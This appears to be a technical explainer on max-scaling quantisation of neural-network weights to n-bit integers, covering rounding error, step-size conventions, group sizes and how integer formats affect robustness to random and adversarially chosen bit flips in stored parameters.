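# Rounding trained weights to n-bit integers with a maximum-based scale, and what it does to a model's resistance to corrupted parameters

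## What is weight quantisation, and how can stored weights go wrong?

Weight quantisation means storing a neural network's weights as small integers instead of the floating-point numbers that training produced. Engineers do it to make a model smaller and usually faster to run. It also affects reliability and security, because a memory fault that switches a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back changes an integer quite differently from a floating-point number.

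An artificial neuron multiplies each input $x_i$ by a number called a weight, $w_i$, and usually passes the sum, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, through a simple non-linear function. A network consists of many layers of these neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The weights then normally stay fixed, and a copy of them is held in memory while the model runs. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) gives the size of that copy as 15.2 gigabytes for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

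### Floating-point numbers and signed integers

Floating point is the binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign bit $s$, an exponent field $e$ that sets the order of magnitude, and a mantissa field $m$ that holds the digits. Its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-\text{bias}} \times 1.m$$

where the bias is a constant that makes negative powers possible (127 in FP32 and BF16, 15 in FP16). The weight 0.5, for instance, is $2^{-1} \times 1.0$, so in BF16 its exponent field holds 126 and its mantissa is all zeros. Three formats matter here:

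| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | about 65,500 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 is FP32 with most of the mantissa cut off, so it covers the same wide range with only two to three decimal digits of precision. All three formats reserve the exponent pattern of all ones for infinity and "not a number", the marker for an undefined result, so corruption can turn a floating-point weight into either one.

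Nearly every computer stores signed integers in two's complement, which gives each bit a fixed place value. In an $n$-bit integer, the lower bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the top bit is worth $-2^{n-1}$. With four bits the place values are −8, 4, 2 and 1, so 0110 is 4 + 2 = 6 and 1010 is −8 + 2 = −6. Four bits therefore cover the integers from −8 to 7, and eight bits cover −128 to 127. The top bit determines the sign because its magnitude is larger than the sum of all the others (8 against 7 with four bits). Every bit pattern represents an ordinary number, and none represents infinity.

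A quantised weight consists of an integer code and a real-valued step size Δ. The model uses the code times Δ, so a code of 6 with Δ = 0.01 gives a weight of 0.06. All the weights in a weight group share one Δ. A group may be a whole layer, one output channel or a block of, say, 128 weights. Under max-scaling, the largest absolute weight in the group sets Δ. The bit width $n$ is the number of bits per code, and widths of eight and four are usually called INT8 and INT4. The rounding error is the difference between the original weight and the code times Δ.

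### Why quantise a model

INT8 weights take a quarter of the memory of FP32 weights, and INT4 weights take an eighth. At four bits per weight, Chen's 15.2 gigabytes would shrink to about 3.8, plus a little for the step sizes.

Storing weights in fewer bits can make a language model faster. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and when it serves a single user it has to read essentially all its weights from memory for each token, so smaller weights should reduce the wait. Chen measured 62.3 milliseconds per token for Qwen-2.5-7B in BF16 on an NVIDIA L4, a small data-centre graphics processor. One software package for 4-bit weights reduced this to 17.4 milliseconds, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Another took 45.2 milliseconds, and a third, which used a different 4-bit format, took 59.4. All three had cut the weights to about a quarter of their size, so the difference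 comes from how well the software handles compressed weights.

Energy savings are the least consistent benefit of quantisation. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on quantising language models, estimates the energy that specialised chips use to fetch weights from external memory and do the arithmetic. For a single user, the arithmetic accounts for at most 0.2% of the total, so energy per token is proportional to the number of bits read. Measurements on ordinary graphics processors are mixed. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026) compared ten quantisation methods and found that the best 8-bit ones used up to four times less energy than FP32 when the output was short. But *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) found that 8-bit models often used two to three times more energy than FP32 while generating text, and that 4-bit models used about the same amount as FP32.

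Quantisation certainly saves memory, but the energy saving depends on the workload and the code, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Basta's savings are largest when inputs are long and outputs are short. Most of the work is then reading the prompt, which the processor does in large, efficient multiplications. Delavande and colleagues also saw up to fourfold savings in that phase for their larger models. Their losses came from generation, where the software has to unpack the integers at every step and the processor idles at around 120 watts between many small operations.

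### Rounding after training, or training with the rounding

There are two ways to produce integer weights. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a trained model without retraining it. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

In quantisation-aware training, as described in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights. On each forward pass, it rounds them to values that integer codes can represent and uses the rounded weights to compute the network's output. It then applies the weight update to the master copy. Rounding is a staircase function, flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero there and gives the learning algorithm no information about how to adjust the weights. The usual fix, the straight-through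 estimator, treats rounding on the backward pass as if it left the number unchanged. This approximation is crude, but it often recovers accuracy that plain rounding loses.

The distinction matters for robustness because only quantisation-aware training changes what the network has learned. If a finished model tolerates bit flips better after rounding, the new storage format is the likely explanation, since every weight is still within a rounding error of its original value. If a network trained with simulated rounding tolerates them better, the cause may be the format or the different weights that training found, and we cannot tell which from the final accuracy alone. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), which reports some of the most detailed experiments on the subject, uses quantisation-aware training throughout.

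Some post-training methods do more than round each weight to the nearest code. GPTQ, a popular one for language models, rounds a few weights at a time and adjusts those still unrounded to cancel the error in the layer's output. It does this without a training run. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) states that widths below eight bits generally need quantisation-aware training. That looks too strict for large language models, where Basta describes 4-bit GPTQ as a common standard.

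### Where corruption comes from

Radiation, heat and worn-out circuits can flip stored bits, and the stacked memory beside modern AI processors is more prone to this than ordinary server memory. Ko and colleagues collect figures from the operators of large fleets. Huawei counted a mean of 35 errors per device per month in one generation of stacked memory, compared with 0.07 for the conventional memory in ByteDance's servers, though the two fleets differ too much for an exact comparison. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 processors, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. The hardware detected those errors, but an undetected error leaves the model running with a wrong weight.

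Error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair faults, handle many of these errors before they reach the model, but their capacity is limited. Current graphics memory carries two bytes of redundancy per 32-byte block, and some known failures corrupt up to four bytes in one block. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Arithmetic to Logic* that small devices in cars or medical implants often lack the energy and chip area for strong codes.

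Designers also accept bit errors on purpose to save energy. Power consumption varies with the square of the voltage, so running a chip's memory at lower voltage uses less energy, but below a threshold the rate of bit errors rises exponentially as the voltage falls. Stutz and colleagues estimate that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. Standard error-correcting codes would not protect a less tolerant network at that rate, because they repair only one error per word, and 13.5% of all 64-bit words would contain two or more.

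The remaining source is an attacker. Known techniques for deliberate fault injection include Rowhammer, electromagnetic pulses, laser pulses and tampering with the supply voltage.

### Random errors, chosen flips and the measures of damage

The pattern of bit flips affects the model more than their physical cause does. An attacker who lowers the voltage, for example, causes the same kind of scattered errors as a designer who lowers it to save power. Research on the subject mostly uses two idealised patterns.

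In the random model, every stored bit flips independently with the same probability $p$, the bit error rate. A network with $W$ weights of $n$ bits each has $p \cdot n \cdot W$ flips on average. Bacellar and colleagues call this a first-order abstraction. Real faults depart from it because cells get stuck, and a single defective driver circuit in stacked memory can corrupt 32 bits at once. Stutz and colleagues measured one chip whose errors lined up along columns. They report that networks they had trained on uniformly random errors also withstood such patterns, which suggests that the simple model is useful.

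Chosen bit flips are those an adversary selects to do the most harm. Stutz and colleagues give the adversary full access to the network and its gradients, and a fixed budget of flips, with at most one per weight. The adversary can use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to find the weights where a flip would most affect the output. The test is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker could rarely flip every bit selected this way.

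Rounding error differs from both of these because it is fixed and known once the model is quantised, and it is far smaller. For an 8-bit network, Stutz and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels after rounding, meaning the weights have about 2,300 times the power of the error. Random errors in 1% of the bits lowered the ratio to −0.65 decibels, where the errors have more power than the weights.

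The basic measure of robustness is a model's accuracy after some of its bits are flipped, compared with its clean accuracy on the same test. For random errors, researchers repeat the test over many random patterns of flips and plot accuracy against $p$. The spread matters as much as the average, because at some error rates most runs hardly suffer while others collapse. For chosen flips, the common measure is the number needed to push the model down to chance accuracy, the score of blind guessing. This is 10% for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten equal classes, and 25% for a four-way multiple-choice exam. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, use 11.2% for their selection of CIFAR-10 images and 50% for a two-way test.

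The same bit error rate produces different numbers of flips in models with different bit widths. At $p = 10^{-9}$, a model with eight billion weights has about 128 flips in a 16-bit format and about 32 in a 4-bit one. For memory faults, it is fair to compare models at the same bit error rate, because a model stored in fewer bits does have fewer faults. For an attacker who can flip only a fixed number of bits, say twenty, it is better to compare them at the same number of flips.

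Resistance to corrupted parameters is a different property from resistance to manipulated inputs, such as an image altered to fool a classifier, because manipulated inputs leave the stored weights intact.

### Two opposed intuitions

An integer code has a smallest and a largest value, so however its bits flip, the weight stays within a known range. In floating point, a single flip can make a weight enormous. Ko and colleagues note that flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 in BF16 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp everything computed after it. Abumandour and colleagues describe a widespread view that quantisation improves resilience to random flips because one flip can change a lower-precision weight only by a limited amount.

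It is about as easy to argue that integer weights are more fragile, because many bits of a 32-bit number have little effect on its value, while every bit of a 4-bit code matters. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) present both arguments in *The Weight of a Bit*. They expect a flip in an integer weight to have a bounded effect, but warn that an INT4 weight has only 16 possible values, so one flip can shift it by a substantial part of the whole range. Bacellar and colleagues trace a related belief, that high-precision formats are safer because they contain more redundancy, to classical information theory, and argue that later experiments count against it. Both intuitions can be true, because the case for bounded damage compares integers with floating point, while the worry about having too few bits mostly compares narrow integers with wide ones.

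## How does the max-scaling rule turn weights into n-bit integers?

Max-scaling chooses the step size so that the largest weight in a group maps to the largest n-bit integer. The rule takes only a few lines of code, and most mistakes come from special cases and small differences between published versions. These differences have little effect at eight bits but a large effect at two.

### The procedure

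For bit width $n$, let $Q = 2^{n-1} - 1$, the largest integer that $n$ bits can hold in two's complement. $Q$ is 127 at eight bits, 7 at four and 1 at two.

1. Form a weight group.
2. Find the group maximum, $M = \max_i |w_i|$.
3. Set the step size, $\Delta = M/Q = M/(2^{n-1}-1)$.
4. Divide each weight by Δ and round to the nearest integer, $q_i = \mathrm{round}(w_i/\Delta)$.
5. Store each code $q_i$ in $n$ bits, and store Δ once for the whole group, usually as a 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point number.
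6. When the model runs, multiply back: $\hat{w}_i = q_i \Delta$.

Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, call this a common choice of scale, and *OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing generative models, gives the same formula. Researchers studying bit flips also use it. In *LEAN*, Rahaman and Bhunia (2026) set Δ to the largest absolute weight divided by 127 for their 8-bit networks.

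The rule never clips a weight, which would mean replacing an out-of-range value with the nearest end of the range. No weight in the group exceeds $M$ in absolute value, so $w_i/\Delta$ lies between $-Q$ and $Q$, and rounding keeps it there because $Q$ is an integer. The weight with the largest absolute value gets the code $Q$ or $-Q$. Multiplying the codes by $\Delta$ recovers that weight exactly and every other weight to within $\Delta/2$.

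Multiplying back is cheap because the weights share a step size. A neuron's weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_i \hat{w}_i x_i = \Delta \sum_i q_i x_i$$

so the software can apply Δ once, after the sum. If the inputs are small integers too, the processor can do the whole sum in integer arithmetic. *faster-enhancer.c* (2026), which describes speech-enhancement software for ordinary processors, takes this route. Other systems convert the codes back to floating point before multiplying. For faults in stored weights the two approaches start from the same place, because memory holds the integer codes in both.

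### Four weights at three bit widths

In the group [0.50, −0.31, 0.05, −0.02], the maximum $M$ is 0.50, so Δ is 0.50/127 ≈ 0.0039 at eight bits, 0.50/7 ≈ 0.0714 at four bits and 0.50 at two bits. Dividing −0.31 by these step sizes gives −78.74, −4.34 and −0.62, which round to −79, −4 and −1.

| Original | 8-bit code | 8-bit value | 4-bit code | 4-bit value | 2-bit code | 2-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
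| 0.50 | 127 | 0.5000 | 7 | 0.5000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.31 | −79 | −0.3110 | −4 | −0.2857 | −1 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 0.0512 | 1 | 0.0714 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.02 | −5 | −0.0197 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At four bits, memory holds 0111, 1100, 0001 and 0000, plus one copy of Δ. Rounding leaves the largest weight unchanged at every width, while small weights have the largest relative errors. Four-bit rounding increases 0.05 by 43% and turns −0.02 into zero. At two bits, only three values remain, −0.50, 0 and 0.50. The next section shows that how well a network tolerates such changes depends on the bit width.

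### What "uniform", "symmetric" and "fixed-point" mean

The rule is *uniform*, meaning that neighbouring values are Δ apart across the whole range. Floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. BF16 values just above 0.5 are about 0.0039 apart, nearly the same as the 8-bit step in the example, but around 0.02 they are about 0.0001 apart. Small weights therefore lose much more precision than large ones when converted from BF16 to integers.

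The max-scaling rule is *symmetric*, meaning that if $k\Delta$ is an available value then so is $-k\Delta$. The code 0 means exactly zero. Pham, Abraham and Chung (2021) use the word differently in *Training Multi-bit Quantized and Binarized Networks with A Learnable Symmetric Quantizer*. They point out that a grid with an even number of evenly spaced levels can be symmetric only if it leaves out zero. Their 2-bit grid has the values −1.5Δ, −0.5Δ, 0.5Δ and 1.5Δ. They call the usual two's complement grid, which has one extra negative value, "semi-symmetric".

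Strictly, *fixed-point* means that the binary point sits at a fixed place in the integer, so Δ has to be a power of two. With Δ = 1/128, for instance, the code 13 represents 13/128. Max-scaling allows any positive Δ, so its codes are fixed-point only in a looser sense, though that usage is widespread. Pham and colleagues note that researchers often apply the term to any signed integer times a step size, and *QONNX* (2022), a paper on a file format for quantised networks, calls uniform quantisation "a generalized fixed-point representation". Papers on bit flips also usually use the term in this looser sense when they describe weights as fixed-point.

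### The form common in bit-flip research

A widely used version of the rule comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, a paper that introduced a gradient-based search for the most damaging bits in a quantised network. They use one scale per layer. For layer $l$, with floating-point weights $W_l^{fp}$ and bit width $N_q$, they write

$$\Delta w_l = \max(W_l^{fp})/(2^{N_q-1}-1), \qquad W_l = \mathrm{round}(W_l^{fp}/\Delta w_l)\cdot \Delta w_l$$

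and they store only the integer part, $W_l/\Delta w_l$, in two's complement. This is max-scaling except that the absolute value is missing from the maximum.

Taken literally, the formula fails whenever the weight of largest magnitude is negative. Reversing the signs in the example gives the group [−0.50, 0.31, −0.05, 0.02]. The plain maximum is 0.31, so the 8-bit step is about 0.0024 and the weight −0.50 gets the code −205, which is below the signed 8-bit minimum of −128. Clipping the code to −128 turns −0.50 into −0.31, while keeping only the lowest eight bits gives the code 51, a weight of about +0.12. This failure would be common, because in a layer whose weights spread evenly around zero, the weight of largest magnitude is negative about half the time.

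The missing absolute value is almost certainly a slip in the notation, not a description of what the experiments did. Rakin and colleagues say they quantise the weights symmetrically into $2^{N_q}-1$ levels, which requires the absolute maximum. (They also list the codes as running from $-2^{N_q-1}$ to $2^{N_q-1}$, which at eight bits gives 257 values, one more than eight bits can hold.) *T-BFA* (2020), on attacks that push a network towards a chosen wrong answer, repeats the formula without the absolute value. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, write it correctly, but they also include the layer's biases, the constants added to each neuron's weighted sum, when they look for the maximum. A single large bias can therefore make the step coarser for every weight in the layer.

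Rakin and colleagues use the same formula for both post-training quantisation and quantisation-aware training. They retrained their CIFAR-10 networks with the rounding applied at four, six and eight bits, but rounded their networks for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, without retraining.

### The code that goes unused

Max-scaling produces codes from $-Q$ to $Q$, so it uses $2^n - 1$ of the $2^n$ available patterns. The most negative code, $-2^{n-1}$, never appears. This wastes one pattern in 256 at eight bits (−128), one in 16 at four bits (−8) and one in four at two bits (−2). *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes the loss as insignificant at eight bits but recommends reconsidering it at lower widths.

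There are practical reasons to leave out the code −128. On processors without a dedicated instruction for 8-bit multiplication and summing, software may add two products in a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. According to *faster-enhancer.c*, codes up to 127 give a sum of at most 2 × 127 × 127 = 32,258, but −128 could raise it to 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768, which overflows. The same software relies on a processor instruction that cannot negate −128, because +128 does not fit in a signed 8-bit integer. Dropping −128 had no measurable effect on the sound quality.

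The guarantee that −128 never appears assumes exact arithmetic. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, generated about 17 million random numbers, divided each one by 127 to get a scale, and then divided the number by that scale. The result should always be 127, but 16.8% of the results rounded to 128 in BF16, compared with 0.02% in FP16 and none in FP32. Between 64 and 128, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so a quotient that should be 127 can come out as 127.5 and round up. The software clips 128 back to 127 but leaves −128, which is a valid 8-bit code. Chen and colleagues found that this small negative bias usually does no harm when a model runs but worsens 8-bit training. Clamping the codes to the range from $-Q$ to $Q$ after rounding fixes the problem, and Marie and Fujita include this clamp in their description of the rule.

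A memory fault can still produce the unused code. For instance, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit zero turns 00000000 into 10000000, which is −128.

Some quantisers use the extra code deliberately. In *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers*, Colbert, Dash and colleagues (2026) start from the step size $\Delta = M/2^{n-1}$, which is smaller than max-scaling's. If the largest weight is negative, it lands exactly on $-2^{n-1}$. If it is positive, it would need the code $2^{n-1}$, which does not exist, so the quantiser clips it. In the four-weight example, clipping turns 0.50 into 0.4375 at four bits and 0.25 at two. They therefore make Δ negative when the largest weight is positive. The 4-bit codes then become −8, 5, −1 and 0 with Δ = −0.0625, and the code −8 represents 0.50 exactly. This needs no extra storage because the format already has room for the sign of Δ. At two bits, a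 related rule that picks the sign with the smaller squared error raised the accuracy of the language model Llama3 8B from 65.4% to 75.1% of its unquantised level.

*A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) calls max-scaling "restricted range" and contrasts it with a further variant, "full range", which uses $\Delta = 2M/(2^n-1)$ and rounds down. The step at four bits is therefore $M/7$, $M/7.5$ or $M/8$, depending on the convention. At eight bits the largest difference is under 1%, but at two bits $M/Q$ is twice $M/2^{n-1}$, so the choice of denominator matters when comparing low-bit results from different papers.

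### Zero groups, missing rounding and rounded scales

If every weight in a group is zero, then $M$ and Δ are also zero, and the division in step 4 becomes 0/0. Floating-point hardware returns "not a number", and converting that to an integer gives an unpredictable code. A program has to handle this case, usually by testing for $M = 0$ and, if so, storing zero for every code and setting Δ to any positive number, such as 1. The case is most likely in pruned networks, where engineers have set many weights to zero. Colbert and colleagues exclude it from their mathematics by assuming that $M$ is positive.

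Very small weights can cause the same problem if the program stores Δ in FP16. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that rounds to zero. With 8-bit codes, Δ rounds to zero for any group whose largest weight is under about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Another easy mistake is to leave out the rounding. One quantiser in NNI, an open-source toolkit for compressing networks, divides the weights by the correct scale but then converts them directly to 8-bit integers, which discards the fractional part. For example, −78.74 becomes −78 and 12.7 becomes 12. The error can then approach Δ instead of being limited to Δ/2, and it always moves weights towards zero. The same code keeps the largest scale it has computed so far for each layer, so if the weights shrink during training, Δ stays the same and the codes furthest from zero go unused.

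Rounding Δ itself can cause the clipping that max-scaling avoids. Some hardware formats store the scale in only eight bits, as a power of two. Rounding 0.0714 down to the nearest power of two gives 0.0625, and the weight 0.50 would then need the code 8, which is out of range. Chen and colleagues therefore round such scales up. In the example, Δ becomes 0.125, so no weight is clipped, but only the codes from −4 to 4 are used. More generally, a program should compute the codes with the stored value of Δ, since the model will multiply by that value.

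### How many weights should share a scale

The group can be anything from the whole network to a handful of weights. Using one scale for a whole network is simple, but the layer with the largest weight sets the step for all the others. If the largest weight in the network is 2.0 and one layer has no weight above 0.02 in magnitude, the shared step at eight bits is about 0.016, so every weight in that layer rounds to −1, 0 or 1 times the step.

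With one scale per layer, each layer has a step size set by its largest weight. Papers often call this "per-tensor" quantisation, because a layer normally stores its weights as one array, or tensor. (A layer of a language model contains several such arrays, each with its own scale.) Per-channel quantisation gives each output channel its own scale. In an ordinary layer, an output channel consists of all the weights that feed one neuron, which form one row of the weight matrix. Block quantisation splits each row into short runs, often of 32 or 128 weights, and gives each run its own scale.

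Storing one $b$-bit scale for every $g$ weights adds $b/g$ bits per weight. The table shows how much storage 16-bit scales add for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has about 16.8 million weights.

| One scale per | Scales in the layer | Extra bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Shared with all other layers | Practically 0 |
| Layer | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Output channel (4,096 weights) | 4,096 | 0.004 |
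| Block of 128 weights | 131,072 | 0.125 |
| Block of 32 weights | 524,288 | 0.5 |

Per-channel scales take up almost no extra memory, and per-block scales take up a modest amount. At four bits, the weights of Qwen-2.5-7B would take about 3.8 gigabytes, and the scales would add 0.12 gigabytes for blocks of 128 or 0.48 for blocks of 32. An 8-bit scale halves these additions. Blocks also require slightly more arithmetic, because the software must apply a separate Δ to each block's part of the sum.

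Smaller groups help because one unusually large weight reduces the precision of fewer others. At four bits, splitting the four-weight example into [0.50, −0.31] and [0.05, −0.02] leaves the first pair's results unchanged but gives the second pair its own step of about 0.0071. The second pair's codes become 7 and −3, and its weights come back as 0.050 and −0.021 instead of 0.071 and 0. Chen and colleagues measured the ratio of the largest value to the typical (root-mean-square) value in Llama-3.1-8B. The median was 6.2 with one group per channel and 2.5 with blocks of 32. Those figures combine weights with activations (the values passed between layers) and training gradients, so the gain for weights alone may differ. Halving the group maximum halves Δ, which reduces the rounding error about as much as one extra bit per weight would. Group size also affects how much damage bit errors do, which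 a later section covers.

Published figures for bits per weight do not always include this overhead. Rahaman and Bhunia describe a format that stores an image classifier at 3.29 bits per weight by giving more bits to its more sensitive weights. They state that this figure excludes the scales and the map that records how many bits each weight has. The map alone would take two bits per weight uncompressed, or about one bit compressed.

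### Asymmetric quantisation and other ways to choose the scale

Max-scaling wastes part of its range when the weights in a group lean to one side. In the example nothing lies below −0.31, so the 4-bit codes −5, −6 and −7 are idle. Asymmetric quantisation fits the range to the smallest and largest weights instead. It uses codes from 0 to $2^n - 1$ and a second stored number, the zero-point $z$, which is the code that stands for zero:

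$$\Delta = \frac{\max(w) - \min(w)}{2^n - 1}, \qquad z = \mathrm{round}\left(-\frac{\min(w)}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \hat{w}_i = \Delta\,(q_i - z)$$

At four bits, the example has Δ = 0.81/15 = 0.054 and $z$ = 6. The codes are 15, 0, 7 and 6, which decode to 0.486, −0.324, 0.054 and 0. The step is about a quarter smaller than with max-scaling, but the largest weight is no longer recovered exactly.

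With a zero-point, the neuron's sum becomes $\Delta(\sum_i q_i x_i - z\sum_i x_i)$, so the software also has to add up the inputs at run time. Colbert and colleagues compared two 4-bit formats with blocks of 32 weights, one symmetric and one with a 16-bit zero-point per block. On a server processor, Llama3 8B used 9% less memory with the symmetric format, processed prompts 2.2 times as fast and generated text twice as fast. On one AMD graphics processor, with a different family of models, the symmetric format was only 3% to 7% faster, so the slowdown from a zero-point depends heavily on the hardware and software.

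Trained weights usually spread fairly evenly around zero, so they gain little from a zero-point. Activations are often non-negative, in which case a symmetric range would leave half its codes unused. For these reasons, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, use symmetric quantisation for weights and asymmetric quantisation for activations, which *OneComp* describes as the common pattern.

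Instead of deriving the scale Δ from the largest weight, an engineer can choose the value that minimises the total squared error. A smaller Δ puts the largest weights out of range but represents the others more precisely. In the 2-bit example, max-scaling sets Δ to 0.50 and gives a total squared error of 0.039. Setting Δ to 0.405 turns the first two weights into 0.405 and −0.405 and reduces the error to 0.021, but changes the largest weight.

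With larger groups, clipping the largest weights to get a finer step can be worthwhile at four bits too. Pham and colleagues calculated that the best step for 16 levels is 0.335 standard deviations when the weights have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. That grid reaches about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so roughly 1% of the weights lie beyond it. In a channel of 4,096 such weights, the largest is typically about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, so max-scaling would make the step 0.54 standard deviations, about 60% coarser.

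von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, tested how much the choice matters in practice by quantising five language models with GPTQ under different rules for the scale. At two and three bits, the rule substantially changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. From six bits upwards it made a negligible difference, so max-scaling gives up very little at eight bits.

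## How much does the rounding alone change the model at each bit width?

Rounding to eight bits leaves a language model's accuracy practically unchanged. Rounding to four bits usually lowers it by a few points, and rounding to two bits with max-scaling destroys it. At three bits, accuracy depends heavily on how many weights share a scale. A short calculation predicts most of this pattern.

### The size of the rounding error

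Call the error of one weight $e_i = w_i - \hat{w}_i$. Under max-scaling it never exceeds Δ/2 in size, and the typical error is smaller than this bound. If the step is narrow compared with the spread of the weights, a weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid values, and its error is then spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. The mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} e^2\,de = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

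so the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.29Δ.

Whether that is large depends on the weights. Let σ be their standard deviation, assuming they centre on zero. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the weights, σ², with the power of the error, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{12\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. Max-scaling sets $\Delta = M/Q$ with $Q = 2^{n-1}-1$, so the ratio inside the logarithm becomes $12Q^2\sigma^2/M^2$. This ratio depends only on the number of levels and on $M/\sigma$, the size of the largest weight relative to the spread of the weights.

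In a group of roughly ten thousand weights with a Gaussian distribution, the largest is typically about 4σ from zero. Setting $M = 4\sigma$ gives these figures:

| Bit width | Step Δ | SNR from the formula | Typical error relative to σ | Weights that round to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031σ | 40.8 dB | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.13σ | 28.6 dB | 3.7% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.57σ | 15.7 dB | 16% | 22% |
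| 3 | 1.33σ | 8.3 dB | 38% | 50% |
| 2 | 4σ | −1.2 dB (actually 0.6 dB) | 93% | 95% |

Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which divides the error power by four and adds about 6 dB. The gain is larger at the lowest bit widths because $Q$ more than doubles there, from 1 to 3 to 7. Going from three bits to four adds 7.4 dB.

These ratios describe the weights, but rounding affects the next layer through each neuron's output. The error in that output is $\sum_i e_i x_i$. If the individual errors $e_i$ are independent, they partly cancel, as the terms of the correct sum do, so the output has about the same signal-to-noise ratio as the weights. Von Berg and colleagues prove a version of this for a layer with random Gaussian weights and inputs that vary in enough different directions. As the layer gets wider, its relative output error converges to the mean squared error of rounding a single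 Gaussian number. Trained networks need not meet either condition.

### Where the formula fails

At two bits the step is as large as the largest weight, so the assumption behind Δ²/12 no longer holds. The grid has only the values −4σ, 0 and 4σ. Every weight smaller than 2σ in magnitude rounds to zero, so its error is as large as the weight itself. The effect is closer to removing most of the layer's weights than to adding noise to them.

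Von Berg and colleagues give an exact expression for Gaussian weights. With σ = 1, the mean squared error is

$$1 - 4\Delta\sum_{j=0}^{Q-1} g\!\left(\left(j+\tfrac12\right)\Delta\right), \qquad g(x) = \varphi(x) - x\,(1-\Phi(x))$$

where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ the probability of falling below $x$. For $Q = 1$ and Δ = 4 it gives 0.86, while Δ²/12 gives 1.33. The formula is therefore too pessimistic, but the true figure is hardly better news. Replacing every weight with zero would produce an error of exactly 1, so max-scaled 2-bit codes remove only 14% of the error that deleting the layer would cause.

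For Gaussian weights, the simple formula is accurate to within 1% when Δ is below about 2σ, as it is in every other row of the table. In a group with a larger $M/\sigma$, the formula can fail at three or even four bits.

The same expression shows how far max-scaling is from the best possible step. Von Berg and colleagues calculate the step that minimises the expected error as 1.22σ at two bits, 0.65σ at three, 0.35σ at four and 0.031σ at eight. The max-scaled step is within 2% of that optimum at eight bits. At four bits it is about 60% larger than the optimum, which loses 3 dB, and at three bits it is twice as large, which loses 5 dB. At two bits it is more than three times as large and gives 0.6 dB, whereas the optimal step would give 7.2 dB.

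### One large weight spoils the group

Max-scaling sets the step size Δ from the largest weight in the group, so one outlier makes every other weight less precise. If the largest weight is 40σ instead of 4σ, Δ grows tenfold and the power of the rounding error grows a hundredfold. The signal-to-noise ratio of the other weights falls by 20 dB, which is equivalent to losing more than three bits.

With 8-bit codes the group still has 20.8 dB, somewhere between ordinary 4-bit and 5-bit rounding, and the model will probably cope. With 4-bit codes the step becomes 5.7σ, so 99.6% of the ordinary weights round to zero. The outlier itself comes through exactly. (The same outlier also enlarges the damage from bit flips, since they scale with Δ too.)

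Splitting a row of 4,096 weights into groups of 128 confines an outlier's effect to one of the 32 groups. Small groups help a little even without outliers, because the largest of 128 Gaussian weights is typically about 2.8σ, compared with 3.8σ for 4,096. The smaller maximum reduces rounding noise by 2.7 dB.

The benefit of giving each small block of weights its own scale can be larger in real models. Based on the ratios that Chen, Wu and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit rounding would give roughly 11.8 dB with one scale per channel and 19.7 dB with blocks of 32. That difference is larger than the gain from adding one bit.

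### What plain rounding does to language models

Researchers usually measure the damage from rounding with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity also depends on the test text and procedure, so values are comparable only within a paper.

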